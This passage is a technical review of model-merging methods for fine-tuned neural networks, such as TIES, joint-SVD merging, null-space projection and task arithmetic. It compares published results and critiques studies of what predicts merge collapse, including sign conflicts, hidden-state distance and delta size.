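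That comparison is somewhat unfair to the joint basis. TIES trims the entries that represent the smallest changes. Without rescaling, DRM-H instead ranks the entries of the blocks $V_t^{\top}$, which leave out the strength of each direction, so trimming can keep entries that represent tiny changes and remove ones that represent large changes. Ranking the changes by their actual size in the new coordinates, as KnOTS does, would have been closer to TIES.

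The version without trimming gives a cleaner comparison because it only applies sign election and disjoint averaging along the new output axes. Rescaling has no effect when nothing is trimmed. With the default coefficient, this version scored 74.9 on ViT-B/32 and 72.4 on T5-Base. TIES in the original coordinates scored 74.3 and 73.7 after a search over both its coefficient and the share of entries to trim. The new axes may have helped sign election a little on ViT-B/32, but the scores give no evidence that they did on T5-Base.

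Compared with the untrimmed version, trimming without rescaling lowered the score by 1.4 points on ViT-B/32 and 3.8 on T5-Base, while trimming after rescaling raised it by 2.6 and 1.2 points. So in the joint basis, trimming helps only if it removes about the same share of entries from every direction.

The evidence for sign election is weaker. Removing it lowered DRM-H's score by 0.9 points on ViT-B/32 but raised it by 3.1 points on T5-Base, where it then matched task arithmetic. If opposite signs in the joint basis reliably marked harmful conflicts, removing sign election should have lowered both scores. Chaichana and colleagues call the T5 result surprising and don't explain it.

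### Even trimming, size and a random basis

The benefit of the rescaling must come mostly from how the method trims the stronger directions, rather than from protecting weak directions that matter to one task. When Chaichana and colleagues discarded the weakest directions of the joint SVD before merging ViT-B/32 or T5-Base models, accuracy declined only slightly until they had removed about 80% of the directions.

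Perpendicular rows don't seem to explain the gains either. When the joint SVD is split into one block per model, the rows within a block are no longer perpendicular, and forcing them to be perpendicular again sharply reduced accuracy.

If the gain comes from trimming rows evenly, an SVD may not be necessary. A random rotation of the outputs mixes all the rows of a delta, so the new rows have roughly equal lengths and trimming affects them about equally. All the models would share the random axes, which would be unrelated to their tasks. If TIES in this basis matched DRM-H, even trimming would explain the gain. If it did no better than ordinary TIES, the explanation would be the directions found by the SVD. A simpler control would keep the original axes and rescale each row of each delta before trimming.

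Chaichana and colleagues report neither control. The closest result is in *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap*, where the sparse autoencoder method lost only about half a point when a random projection replaced its learned dictionary. Sharing a basis is clearly not enough by itself. DRM-V has a shared basis and the same rescaling step, yet without tuning it beat TIES by just 0.3 points on ViT-B/32 and 0.2 on ViT-L/14, and on DeBERTa it fell 12.8 points short of DRM-H.

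The size of the merged delta is another possible explanation. Suppose eight deltas are equally large and have independent, normally distributed entries. With its default settings, TIES then produces a merged delta about 1.6 times as long as any one of them. With ordinary averaging instead of disjoint averaging, the merged delta is about a third as long as one delta, because ordinary averaging divides by eight at every position, even where only one entry is left. The drops of 14.6 and 16.1 points in the table could therefore come largely from a merged delta that is too small, which a higher coefficient would partly correct. But size can't explain all of DRM-H's lead over TIES on ViT-B/32, because tuning the coefficient and the trimming rate for both methods still left a gap of four points.

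Chaichana and colleagues also checked whether trimming in the joint basis reduces sign conflicts between the original entries. When they trimmed with DRM-H and mapped the deltas back, an average of 71.0% of entries shared the majority sign on ViT-B/32 and 70.6% on Llama. With direct trimming, the averages were 86.6% and 91.0%. They conclude that the method works without making the original signs agree more.

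Most of this difference comes from zeros rather than conflict. Direct trimming scores high mainly because it leaves so many zeros, and mapping a trimmed delta back from the joint basis fills them in. Eight random signs at every position would agree 64% of the time on average, and five would agree 69%. The mapped-back deltas exceed those levels by about seven points on ViT-B/32 and two on Llama. The lower percentages are therefore not evidence that the joint basis creates or tolerates conflicts.

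### Removing the directions that other tasks use

Joint Null-Space Projection, the method by Xia that removes from each delta the input directions other tasks use, produced a much larger gain over TIES. For each weight matrix, it takes the 16 strongest input directions of every task's delta. If the columns of $Q_i$ are perpendicular directions that span those of all tasks except $i$, the merged model is

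$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_{\text{base}}+\sum_i \Delta W^{(i)}\,(I-Q_iQ_i^{\top})$$

Suppose task A's delta responds to inputs along (1, 0) and task B's to inputs along (0.6, 0.8), each with strength 1. With plain addition, an input for A would also trigger B's change at a strength of 0.6. The projection turns A's input direction into (0.64, −0.48) and B's into (0, 0.8). An input for one task no longer triggers the other's change, but it triggers its own at only 64% of the original strength. If both tasks had used the same direction, the projection would have deleted both changes.

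On eight image tasks with ViT-B/16, this method reached 89.45%, compared with 77.57% for TIES and 75.23% for task arithmetic, each with the best coefficient found by a search. With another research group's fine-tuned models, it beat TIES by 9.1 to 12.6 points across three classifier sizes. Other methods based on singular directions also did well. *Task Singular Vectors* scored 87.22%, and WUDI, a merging method that also needs no data, scored 88.47%.

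Xia trained each specialist only once and warns that the small leads over these methods could disappear with another training run. AlphaMerging, a related method, has a published score of 89.9% but scored 87.22% when Xia reimplemented it. A difference of this size would not erase the lead over TIES.

These results don't show that trimming and sign election work in the right basis, because Joint Null-Space Projection uses neither. Removing the overlap between tasks also didn't make raw entries safe to edit. When Xia applied TIES to the projected deltas, accuracy fell from 89.45% to 75.55%, slightly below TIES alone, and applying DARE instead gave 86.99%. Part of the fall with TIES could reflect a poor scaling coefficient, since raising the coefficient from 1 to 1.5 in the ordinary comparison lowered TIES's accuracy by eight points.

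The best evidence that overlapping input directions cause interference comes from a sequential version, which removes from each task's delta only the directions used by earlier tasks. With eight directions per task, this lowered average accuracy from 88.03% to 69.64%. SUN397, a scene-recognition task, came after all the others, so its own projected delta was the same in the joint and sequential versions. Its accuracy still fell from 71.38% in the joint version to 36.14% in the sequential one. The drop must have come from the other tasks' deltas, because nothing else had changed.

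Xia acknowledges that these controls can't show whether random directions would work as well as singular ones. That seems unlikely for this method. In one attention matrix, the 112 directions used by the other seven tasks contained 79% of the length of the delta for handwritten digits, while 112 random directions contained 38%. Removing the random directions would leave over 90% of the delta's length, so the merged model would probably behave much like one made by simply adding the deltas.

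### Shared changes that add up too often

A plain sum performs very poorly on these image tasks. The table compares it with merges that shrink or remove different parts of the sum. The last column covers Xia's merges of RoBERTa-large on GLUE language tasks.

| Merge | ViT-B/16, image tasks | RoBERTa-large, language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 26.54 | 39.76 |
| Sum scaled by 0.2 | 75.23 | 59.70 |
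| Sum without its 16 strongest input directions | 86.51 | 63.28 |
| Joint Null-Space Projection | 89.45 | 31.43 |
| Strongest shared directions averaged, the rest projected | – | 69.45 |

Removing 16 input directions per matrix from the sum raised the image score by 60 points. This crude version ignores which tasks conflict, but it recovers three quarters of Joint Null-Space Projection's lead over TIES. The gain on these tasks depends on which part of the sum one reduces, not on making the merged delta smaller overall. By the lengths Xia reports, the projected merge moves the weights more than three times as far as the sum scaled by 0.2, and it is 14 points more accurate.

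Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, explain why a few directions can do so much harm. If eight tasks all make the same useful change, a plain sum makes it eight times too strong. Multiplying the sum by 0.2 still leaves that change at 1.6 times its proper strength, while a change that only one task needs shrinks to a fifth. No single coefficient can correct both. Tasks can therefore interfere with each other even when they agree, and a vote on signs would not detect the problem because identical changes have the same signs.

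To measure the excess, they apply an SVD to the summed delta. Let $u_r$ be one of its output directions and $a_{i,r}=u_r^{\top}\Delta W^{(i)}$ the part of task $i$'s delta that writes to that direction. The sum multiplies task $i$'s own response there by

$$s_{i,r}=1+\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{a_{j,r}\cdot a_{i,r}}{\lVert a_{i,r}\rVert^2}$$

A value of 1 means that the other tasks leave the response unchanged, a value below 1 means that they partly cancel it, and eight identical changes would give a value of 8. On eight image tasks, the products between tasks were mostly positive in the strongest directions, so the sum was most inflated there. Several other merging methods produced the same pattern, although some also left certain directions too weak.

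Li and colleagues correct this by rescaling the singular values of the merged delta without changing its directions. The ideal factor for a single task is $1/s_{i,r}$, but all the tasks share one strength per direction, so the correction has to be a compromise. Changing only these strengths improved task arithmetic by 13.0%. The method needs the singular directions to locate the excess, but it involves no decisions about individual entries and doesn't require a direction to represent a single feature.

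Part of the effect of disjoint averaging may also come from avoiding over-counting, since it counts a change shared by all eight models only once while keeping at full strength a change that only one model makes. A joint SVD could make this work better by putting changes shared by many tasks and changes specific to one task in separate rows. A shared basis could then help even if its axes are not features, but the ablations in Decom-Renorm-Merge don't test this.

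### A failure on RoBERTa-large

On RoBERTa-large, Joint Null-Space Projection scored 31.43, well below the scaled sum used in task arithmetic and eight points below the plain sum. Scaling explains part of the gap to task arithmetic, as Xia points out, because the projection uses a coefficient of 1. It can't explain the gap to the plain sum, which uses the same coefficient. The tasks' input directions overlapped slightly less than those of the image tasks, so overlap alone doesn't predict whether the projection will help.

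The scores on individual tasks suggest a possible cause. With the plain sum, the model scored 80.4 at recognising duplicate questions but only 50.1 at classifying sentiment, which is chance level. Removing the sum's 16 strongest input directions lowered the duplicate-question score to 21.7 and raised the sentiment score to 91.9. Perhaps the delta for duplicate questions was so strong that it outweighed most of the others. Joint Null-Space Projection would not correct that, because it removes from a delta only what other tasks also use and leaves the rest at full strength. Xia doesn't test this explanation.

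A modified version did much better. It averages the tasks' changes along the eight strongest input directions of the sum and applies the projection only to what remains. It scored 69.45, the best result on RoBERTa-large. This fits the idea that merging should keep shared changes but count them once. However, Xia chose the number of shared directions by trying five values on the same tasks, and the merged model scored only 31.5 on duplicate questions.

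### Merging whatever models are available

Most of these comparisons use models trained for the experiment, each on one clearly defined task. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead merged models that other people had published. They collected 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The versions ranged from maths and medical models to ones with their safety training removed. They merged random subsets of these versions, 15 for each size below 12, and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks.

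The table gives the average difference from the original model in percentage points. Iso-C takes the SVD of the summed delta and sets all its singular values to their average. Subspace boosting raises only the smaller ones.

| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Task Singular Vectors | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
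| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with subspace boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |

Task arithmetic improved on the original model in every merge of six or more versions. For three of the four models, it also beat the best single fine-tuned version. *Task Singular Vectors* and Iso-C, which had done well on image classifiers, got worse as more versions were merged. With all 12 versions, neither improved on any of the four original models. Adding subspace boosting to task arithmetic hurt small merges and made little difference to large ones.

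Hitit and colleagues tested whether a merged model becomes better in general, whereas the image experiments tested whether it keeps each specialist's skill. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat the original model on these benchmarks, and the average fine-tuned version scored 1.1 points lower than the original. A method that stays close to the original therefore has an advantage. Their version of task arithmetic stays close because it divides the summed delta by the number of models, which makes it a plain average.

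The methods also changed the weights by very different amounts. The merged deltas of task arithmetic and TIES generally had lengths below 50, while those of *Task Singular Vectors* and Iso-C often had lengths between 100 and 300, and even greater ones for the 8-billion-parameter models. Hitit and colleagues suggest that large changes cause the losses. When they stopped dividing by the number of models, task arithmetic also deteriorated quickly as they raised its coefficient.

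For TIES, Hitit and colleagues chose a coefficient of 0.1 after finding that accuracy fell steadily as it rose to 1.9. The best value in Xia's image experiments was 1, and Chaichana and colleagues searched no lower than 0.8. Hitit and colleagues report no such sweep for *Task Singular Vectors* or Iso-C, which they ran at a coefficient of 1. Their study is good evidence against using these methods at that coefficient on a random collection of language models. It can't show that the shared directions themselves are at fault, since a smaller coefficient might have done no harm.

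The deltas of these published models were nearly perpendicular to each other, like those in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. Averaging is relatively safe in such cases because dividing by the number of models shrinks unrelated changes. Hitit and colleagues argue that TIES weakens this effect because its trimming and sign election steps discard small entries and entries with opposing signs, which would otherwise help cancel the sum.

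Hitit and colleagues also merged three medical and three mathematical versions of Qwen3 to see whether more distinct specialisms would help. On Qwen3 8B, merging all six did about as well on each subject as merging only the three specialists in that subject, whichever method they used. On Qwen3 4B, the two merges differed more under Iso-C and task arithmetic with subspace boosting. They conclude that the more elaborate methods succeed when the models have distinct roles. But this experiment compares merges only with other merges. It shows that adding a second subject did little extra damage on the larger model, which could also happen if merging the three specialists had already lost much of what they knew.

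## What predicts that a merge will fail

If the same weight position had unrelated functions in two fine-tuned models, we should not be able to predict much about how well the models merge by counting the positions where their deltas disagree. Several research groups tested this in 2026, and most found that disagreement between entries is a poor predictor, but they don't agree on a better one.

### Conflict between weights or between representations

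In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) took 64 LoRA versions of Mistral-7B from a public collection, drew 25 random groups of eight, and merged each group by averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. They also fine-tuned eight language models, from T5-Base to Qwen2.5-14B, separately on eight sentence-classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark, and merged the eight versions of each model with five methods.

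They measure failure by how far the merged model falls below each specialist on that specialist's own task. If the specialist scores 80 and the merged model scores 60, the loss is 25%. In about two thirds of the Mistral groups, the loss exceeded 30% on at least one task.

The task mattered more than the merging method. In an analysis of variance, the p-values for the task were about 10⁻³⁶ for GLUE and 10⁻⁷ for the Mistral groups, while those for the method were 0.575 and 0.987. The 0.575 is hard to reconcile with the results for DARE, which lost about 42% on average across the eight GLUE models, compared with 21% for plain averaging. The other four methods do differ very little.

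To find out what makes a combination fail, Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of the GLUE models based on Qwen2.5-3B. They computed four measures of conflict between entries at the same positions:

- the share of positions where the signs differ
- the total difference between the entries, divided by the total size of both deltas
- the same ratio, counting only differences at positions with opposite signs
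- the cosine similarity of the deltas

None of these measures correlated significantly with the loss under any merging method. The distance between the two specialists' hidden states in the last layer, computed on five examples from each task, correlated significantly under every method except DARE, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.006. With 28 pairs, those p-values correspond to correlations of about 0.5 to 0.6, while the best position-based measure reached about 0.33. Cao and colleagues conclude that merges collapse because the tasks need incompatible representations rather than because their weight changes conflict. In their survey, Song and Zheng likewise advise checking representations first and treating sign conflicts as a secondary indicator.

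The negative half of this result is weak. With 28 pairs, the test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. Pairs of GLUE tasks may also differ too little in sign conflict for it to predict which merges fail, whether or not a weight position means the same thing in each model. *Bridging Training and Merging Through Momentum-Aware Optimization* (2025) reports sign conflicts at 43 to 45% of positions for every pair of GLUE tasks it tested on BERT, an older language model.

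The evidence that distance between hidden states predicts loss from merging depends heavily on two tasks, QQP (recognising duplicate questions) and WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to). Cao and colleagues score each task's difficulty by how far its specialist's hidden states are from those of the other specialists. Across the eight GLUE tasks, this score correlates at about 0.89 with the smallest loss that any method achieved. Without QQP and WNLI, the correlation over the remaining six tasks is about 0.6, which could easily be chance. In one Mistral group, two tasks lost between 30 and 58% despite having lower difficulty scores than two others that lost at most 16%.

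The researchers also used the score to repair a group. Replacing its most difficult task cut the worst loss under TIES from 70.8% to below 20%. But this was the task that had collapsed, so almost any replacement would have helped.

Measuring the distance between hidden states also assumes that the two models share axes, because it subtracts one model's hidden state from the other's, coordinate by coordinate. If fine-tuning had rotated one model's axes, the distance would be large even though both models represented the same information. A measure that ignores rotations, such as CKA, could distinguish this kind of drift from a real difference in what the tasks need.

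### A floor under the distortion

Cao and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem. Let $h(x;\theta_i)$ be the hidden state of specialist $i$ on input $x$, and let $\Delta$ be the largest distance between any two specialists:

$$\Delta^2=\max_{i,j}\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert h(x;\theta_i)-h(x;\theta_j)\rVert^2$$

The distortion of a merged model $\hat\theta$ is its average squared distance from the specialist it matches worst. The theorem states that

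$$\max_i\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert h(x;\hat\theta)-h(x;\theta_i)\rVert^2\;\ge\;\tfrac14\Delta^2$$

If two specialists' hidden states are 10 units apart, a merged model whose hidden state is halfway between them is 5 units from each. Its distortion, measured as squared distance, is 25, a quarter of the squared distance between the specialists. Moving it closer to one specialist takes it further from the other, so no merged model can have a distortion below 25 for both. This limit follows from the triangle inequality alone, so it applies to every merging method in every basis.

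The theorem also gives an upper bound: for hidden states with $d$ dimensions, some weighted average of the models has a distortion of at most $\frac{d}{2(d+1)}\Delta^2$, or roughly half of $\Delta^2$. This bound assumes that averaging the weights also averages the hidden states. Cao and colleagues derive that from linear mode connectivity, but a low loss along the line between two models doesn't guarantee it. Their introduction also wrongly presents the upper bound as the minimum distortion. Under the same assumption, the halfway point between two models has a distortion of a quarter of $\Delta^2$.

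A merge can work well even when the floor is high. The theorem applies to a merged model that has to match every specialist on the same inputs, but a useful merge only has to match the legal model on legal text and the code model on code. It could do both perfectly even if the two specialists differed enormously on both kinds of text.

### Agreement between entries and the size of the change

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, start from the entries themselves. If $\tau_k$ is the entry of model $k$ at some position and there are $K$ models, their coherence ratio is the square of the average entry divided by the average of the squared entries:

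$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\big(\tfrac1K\sum_k\tau_k\big)^2}{\tfrac1K\sum_k\tau_k^2}$$

| Entry in A | Entry in B | Square of the average | Average of the squares | Difference | Coherence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The difference in the fifth column is the variance of the entries across models, which Lee and colleagues call interference. The last two rows have the same coherence ratio, but the variance is ten thousand times larger in the second-to-last row than in the last, because the ratio measures only how much the models disagree, while the variance also depends on the size of the entries.

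Their warning score is $c\sqrt{I/K}$, where $I$ is the average variance over the MLP layers and $c$ is the coefficient applied to the averaged delta. They tested it on 22 merges from four model families. They counted a merge as destructive if its average score on six general tests fell more than 10 points below the base model's or its perplexity exceeded 100. Seven merges were destructive, and the other fifteen scored above the base model or less than a point below it.

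The score exceeded the threshold for five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues set the threshold using nine merges, then predicted fourteen outcomes in advance and got twelve right. Predicting that every merge would be harmless would have been right for nine of the fourteen. All seven destructive merges used Qwen2.5 models, and four of the five above the threshold included a model trained on code, so it's unclear how well the threshold would work for other model families.

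They also compared the score with alternative statistics. The AUC in the next table is the probability that a randomly chosen destructive merge has a higher value of the statistic than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Statistic | AUC |
|---|---|
| Variance across models (the warning score) | 0.98 |
| Average squared entry | 1.00 |
| Squared entries of the averaged delta | 1.00 |
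| Incoherence (1 minus the coherence ratio) | 0.08 |
| Share of the variance that comes from opposite signs | 0.25 |

The first three statistics grow with the size of the deltas, and they predict collapse almost perfectly. The last two measure only disagreement, and they predict in the wrong direction, because disagreement tended to be lower in the destructive merges than in the harmless ones. The average squared entry separates all 22 outcomes even though it doesn't compare positions, and shuffling the entries of every delta within each layer would leave it unchanged.

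One of the two collapses that the score missed occurred when Lee and colleagues merged Qwen2.5-7B's Coder model with the instruction-tuned version of Coder. The two deltas barely conflicted, so their variance was low, but the general average fell from 68.1 to 39.3. Incompatible tasks are an unlikely cause, since both models are versions of the same code specialist. Because the deltas were nearly identical and the coefficient was one half, the merge moved the base model roughly halfway to Coder. If long training on code had changed the coordinates, a merge halfway between these two working models would be expected to fail, but a steep rise in the loss for some other reason would look the same. Lee and colleagues also merged only the MLP layers, so a mismatch with the unchanged attention layers may have contributed.

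Their most direct test kept the tasks fixed and varied the training. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model averaged 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. After roughly another billion at five times the learning rate, each specialist was better in its own domain, but the merged model scored 35.8. Models trained on the same two tasks can therefore merge with little loss or with a large one, depending on how training has changed their weights.

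### Gradients, overlap and the merging method

*Will it Merge?* (2026) treats mergeability as a trait of a single fine-tuned model, defined by how well its knowledge survives merging with random partners, and relates it to what the base model already knew. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, argue that mergeability also depends on the partner and the merging method. They fine-tuned CLIP image classifiers of two sizes on 20 tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five methods, and fitted a linear formula that uses 28 measures to predict the share of accuracy each merge keeps. On tasks left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated with the real results at an average of 0.54 for one model size and 0.65 for the other.

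The distance between the models' gradients was the most consistent predictor. Pairs with very different gradients merged worse under every method. Removing the six gradient measures from the formula lowered the correlation by about 0.15 and 0.13, while removing the five measures that compare weight deltas directly lowered it by only about 0.01.

The formula also gives higher scores to pairs whose deltas share their strongest input directions. This is surprising, because *Task Singular Vectors* and Xia's projection method both treat such overlap as the cause of interference. But on its own, the overlap barely correlated with merging success (−0.07 to 0.06) in the larger set of results that Zhou and colleagues report in detail. It improves the prediction only as a correction to the other measures, so the formula is weak evidence that overlap helps a merge.

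Similarity between two models' activations predicted merge success for some methods but not others. One similarity measure had a correlation with success of 0.57 for Task Singular Vectors and 0.45 for averaging, but 0.09 for task arithmetic and −0.08 for TIES. If incompatible representations made a pair of models fail to merge under every method, these correlations should be more alike.

For two models, averaging and task arithmetic add the same summed delta and differ only in the coefficient. Yet only two of the five most important measures were the same for both methods, so the measures that predict success seem to depend on how large a step the merge takes.

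*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) describes a method for spotting conflicts between adapters before they finish training. Task labels and adapter sizes alone predicted conflicts poorly, while gradients, activations and the geometry of the weight changes each added information.

### Interference at the output

One could also run the merged model and measure how far its behaviour departs from a simple sum of the separate changes. Suppose a coordinate of the hidden state is 1 in the base model, 3 with the legal delta and 4 with the code delta. If the effects added up, it would be 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 with both. If it is actually 7, the remaining 1 is the cross-term:

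$$I=h^{AB}-h^{A}-h^{B}+h^{\text{base}}$$

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* examines this quantity and a related ratio at the output, which compares the unexpected part of the merged model's next-word probabilities with the effects of the separate deltas. The main experiments used LoRA versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B for six tasks. Adding all six deltas with a coefficient of 1.5 reduced the average code score from about 0.9 for the specialists to 0.42. Other merging methods gave these results in the same setting:

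| Method | Code score | Interference at the output | Distance from the specialists' hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The best merge has the most interference by the output measure, whereas the distance between hidden states ranks the four methods correctly. The output measure's ranking is reversed partly because each method has its own additive prediction. When all four were compared with the same prediction, their output ratios differed by less than 0.02. On Qwen2.5-7B, with standard maths and code tests, the ranking was no longer reversed, but the output measure hardly varied where the damage was worst. The hidden-state distance still gave the right order there, in the one run that met the study's criterion for collapse.

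Removing the cross-term didn't repair the collapsed model. Holding the hidden states at their additive prediction throughout the text still gave a code score of only 0.25 to 0.39. The collapse therefore came from the sum of the separate changes, not from an interaction between them. Lowering the coefficient did help. In the 7B run, the average drop on code was 30.2% with a coefficient of 2 and 10.5% with a coefficient of 1.

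These results support Cao and colleagues in one respect, since hidden states were again more informative. But the table gives the distance between the merged model and its specialists, which one can compute only after merging. This distance may also reflect the length of the merged delta. Trimming and disjoint averaging shorten the delta, while DARE's rescaling lengthens it, so ranking the four methods by length would probably give the same order.

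The output ratio also depends on the prompt. Putting a request in an instruction template made the effects of the separate deltas about 13 times larger, while the interaction stayed the same or grew to at most about 2.5 times its size, so the ratio fell sharply. *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?* (2026), a companion study, recommends testing merged models on plain prompts as well, because prompts in the fine-tuning format can hide interference.

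### Why the studies disagree

Crisostomi notes that researchers have no established formal definition of interference. They don't share a definition of failure either.

| Study | Models | What counts as failure | Best predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Groups of eight language models, and 28 pairs | Falling below each specialist on its own task | Distance between the specialists' hidden states |
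| Lee and colleagues | 22 merges of two to eight language models | Falling far below the base model on general tests | Size of the weight deltas |
| Zhou and colleagues | 190 pairs of image classifiers | Losing a share of the specialists' accuracy | Gradient distance, combined with other measures |
| *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* | Up to six LoRA versions of small language models | Collapsing on maths and code | Distance between merged and specialist hidden states |

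The same merge can succeed by one definition and fail by another. Lee and colleagues propose a repair called PRISM, which averages the deltas and keeps only the entries that stand out against the variance. For Qwen2.5-7B's maths and code specialists, the result has 2.2% of the plain average's length. It scores 67.8 on the general tests, almost the same as the base model's 68.0, so the repair counts as a success. But it scores 30.2 on a harder maths test where the specialist scores 53.6, which Cao and colleagues would record as a loss of 44%. (Shrinking the plain average to the same length did equally well on the general tests, so the small size of the change explains most of the rescue.)

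Some of the GLUE failures may come from a strong bias towards one answer, or a change in the answer format, rather than from damaged representations. Several merged models score 63.2% on QQP, about the same as a model that calls every pair of questions different. On WNLI, which has two possible answers, Qwen2.5-14B scored 12.7% after averaging, far worse than guessing.

The size of the deltas could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Doubling every delta would not change any of the four position-based measures that Cao and colleagues tested, but it would normally increase the distance between hidden states. Their comparison of weights with representations is therefore partly a comparison of measures that ignore size with one that includes it. They don't report how well the lengths of the deltas predict the losses.

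The mixed evidence on cosine similarity fits this explanation too. According to *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and colleagues made a merge collapse by raising the similarity between the deltas while keeping each model's own performance fixed, but Marczak and colleagues found only a weak correlation between similarity and the gain from merging. Similar deltas sum to a longer one because their shared changes add together.

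The view that conflict comes from representations would be weakened if hidden-state distance no longer predicted losses among deltas of equal size, or if models with very similar hidden states still collapsed when merged. Qwen2.5's two Coder models are an obvious pair to check. The size explanation would be weakened if small deltas often caused collapse. The Mistral adapters might provide such cases, since some tasks lost more than 70%, but confirming this would require measuring their deltas and testing the merged models against the base.

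Testing whether positions share a meaning is harder, because the coherence ratio is less tied to single entries than it looks. Lee and colleagues total both parts of the ratio over a layer before dividing. For two deltas of equal length, the result is

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{1+\cos(\tau_1,\tau_2)}{2}$$

The maths and code deltas have an average cosine similarity of 0.26, which gives a ratio of 0.63, the value Lee and colleagues report. Like cosine similarity, this ratio doesn't depend on the choice of axes, so it can only be evidence for shared coordinates, not for the meaning of individual entries.

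The share of positions where the models' deltas have opposite signs depends on the choice of axes. One could compute this share in the original coordinates and again after applying the same random rotation to every model, using merges with deltas of equal length and the same coefficient. If the original share predicted losses on the specialists' own tasks better than the rotated one, the original coordinates would carry information that an arbitrary basis lacks. If both predicted the losses equally well, there would be no reason to prefer the original axes for sign election.
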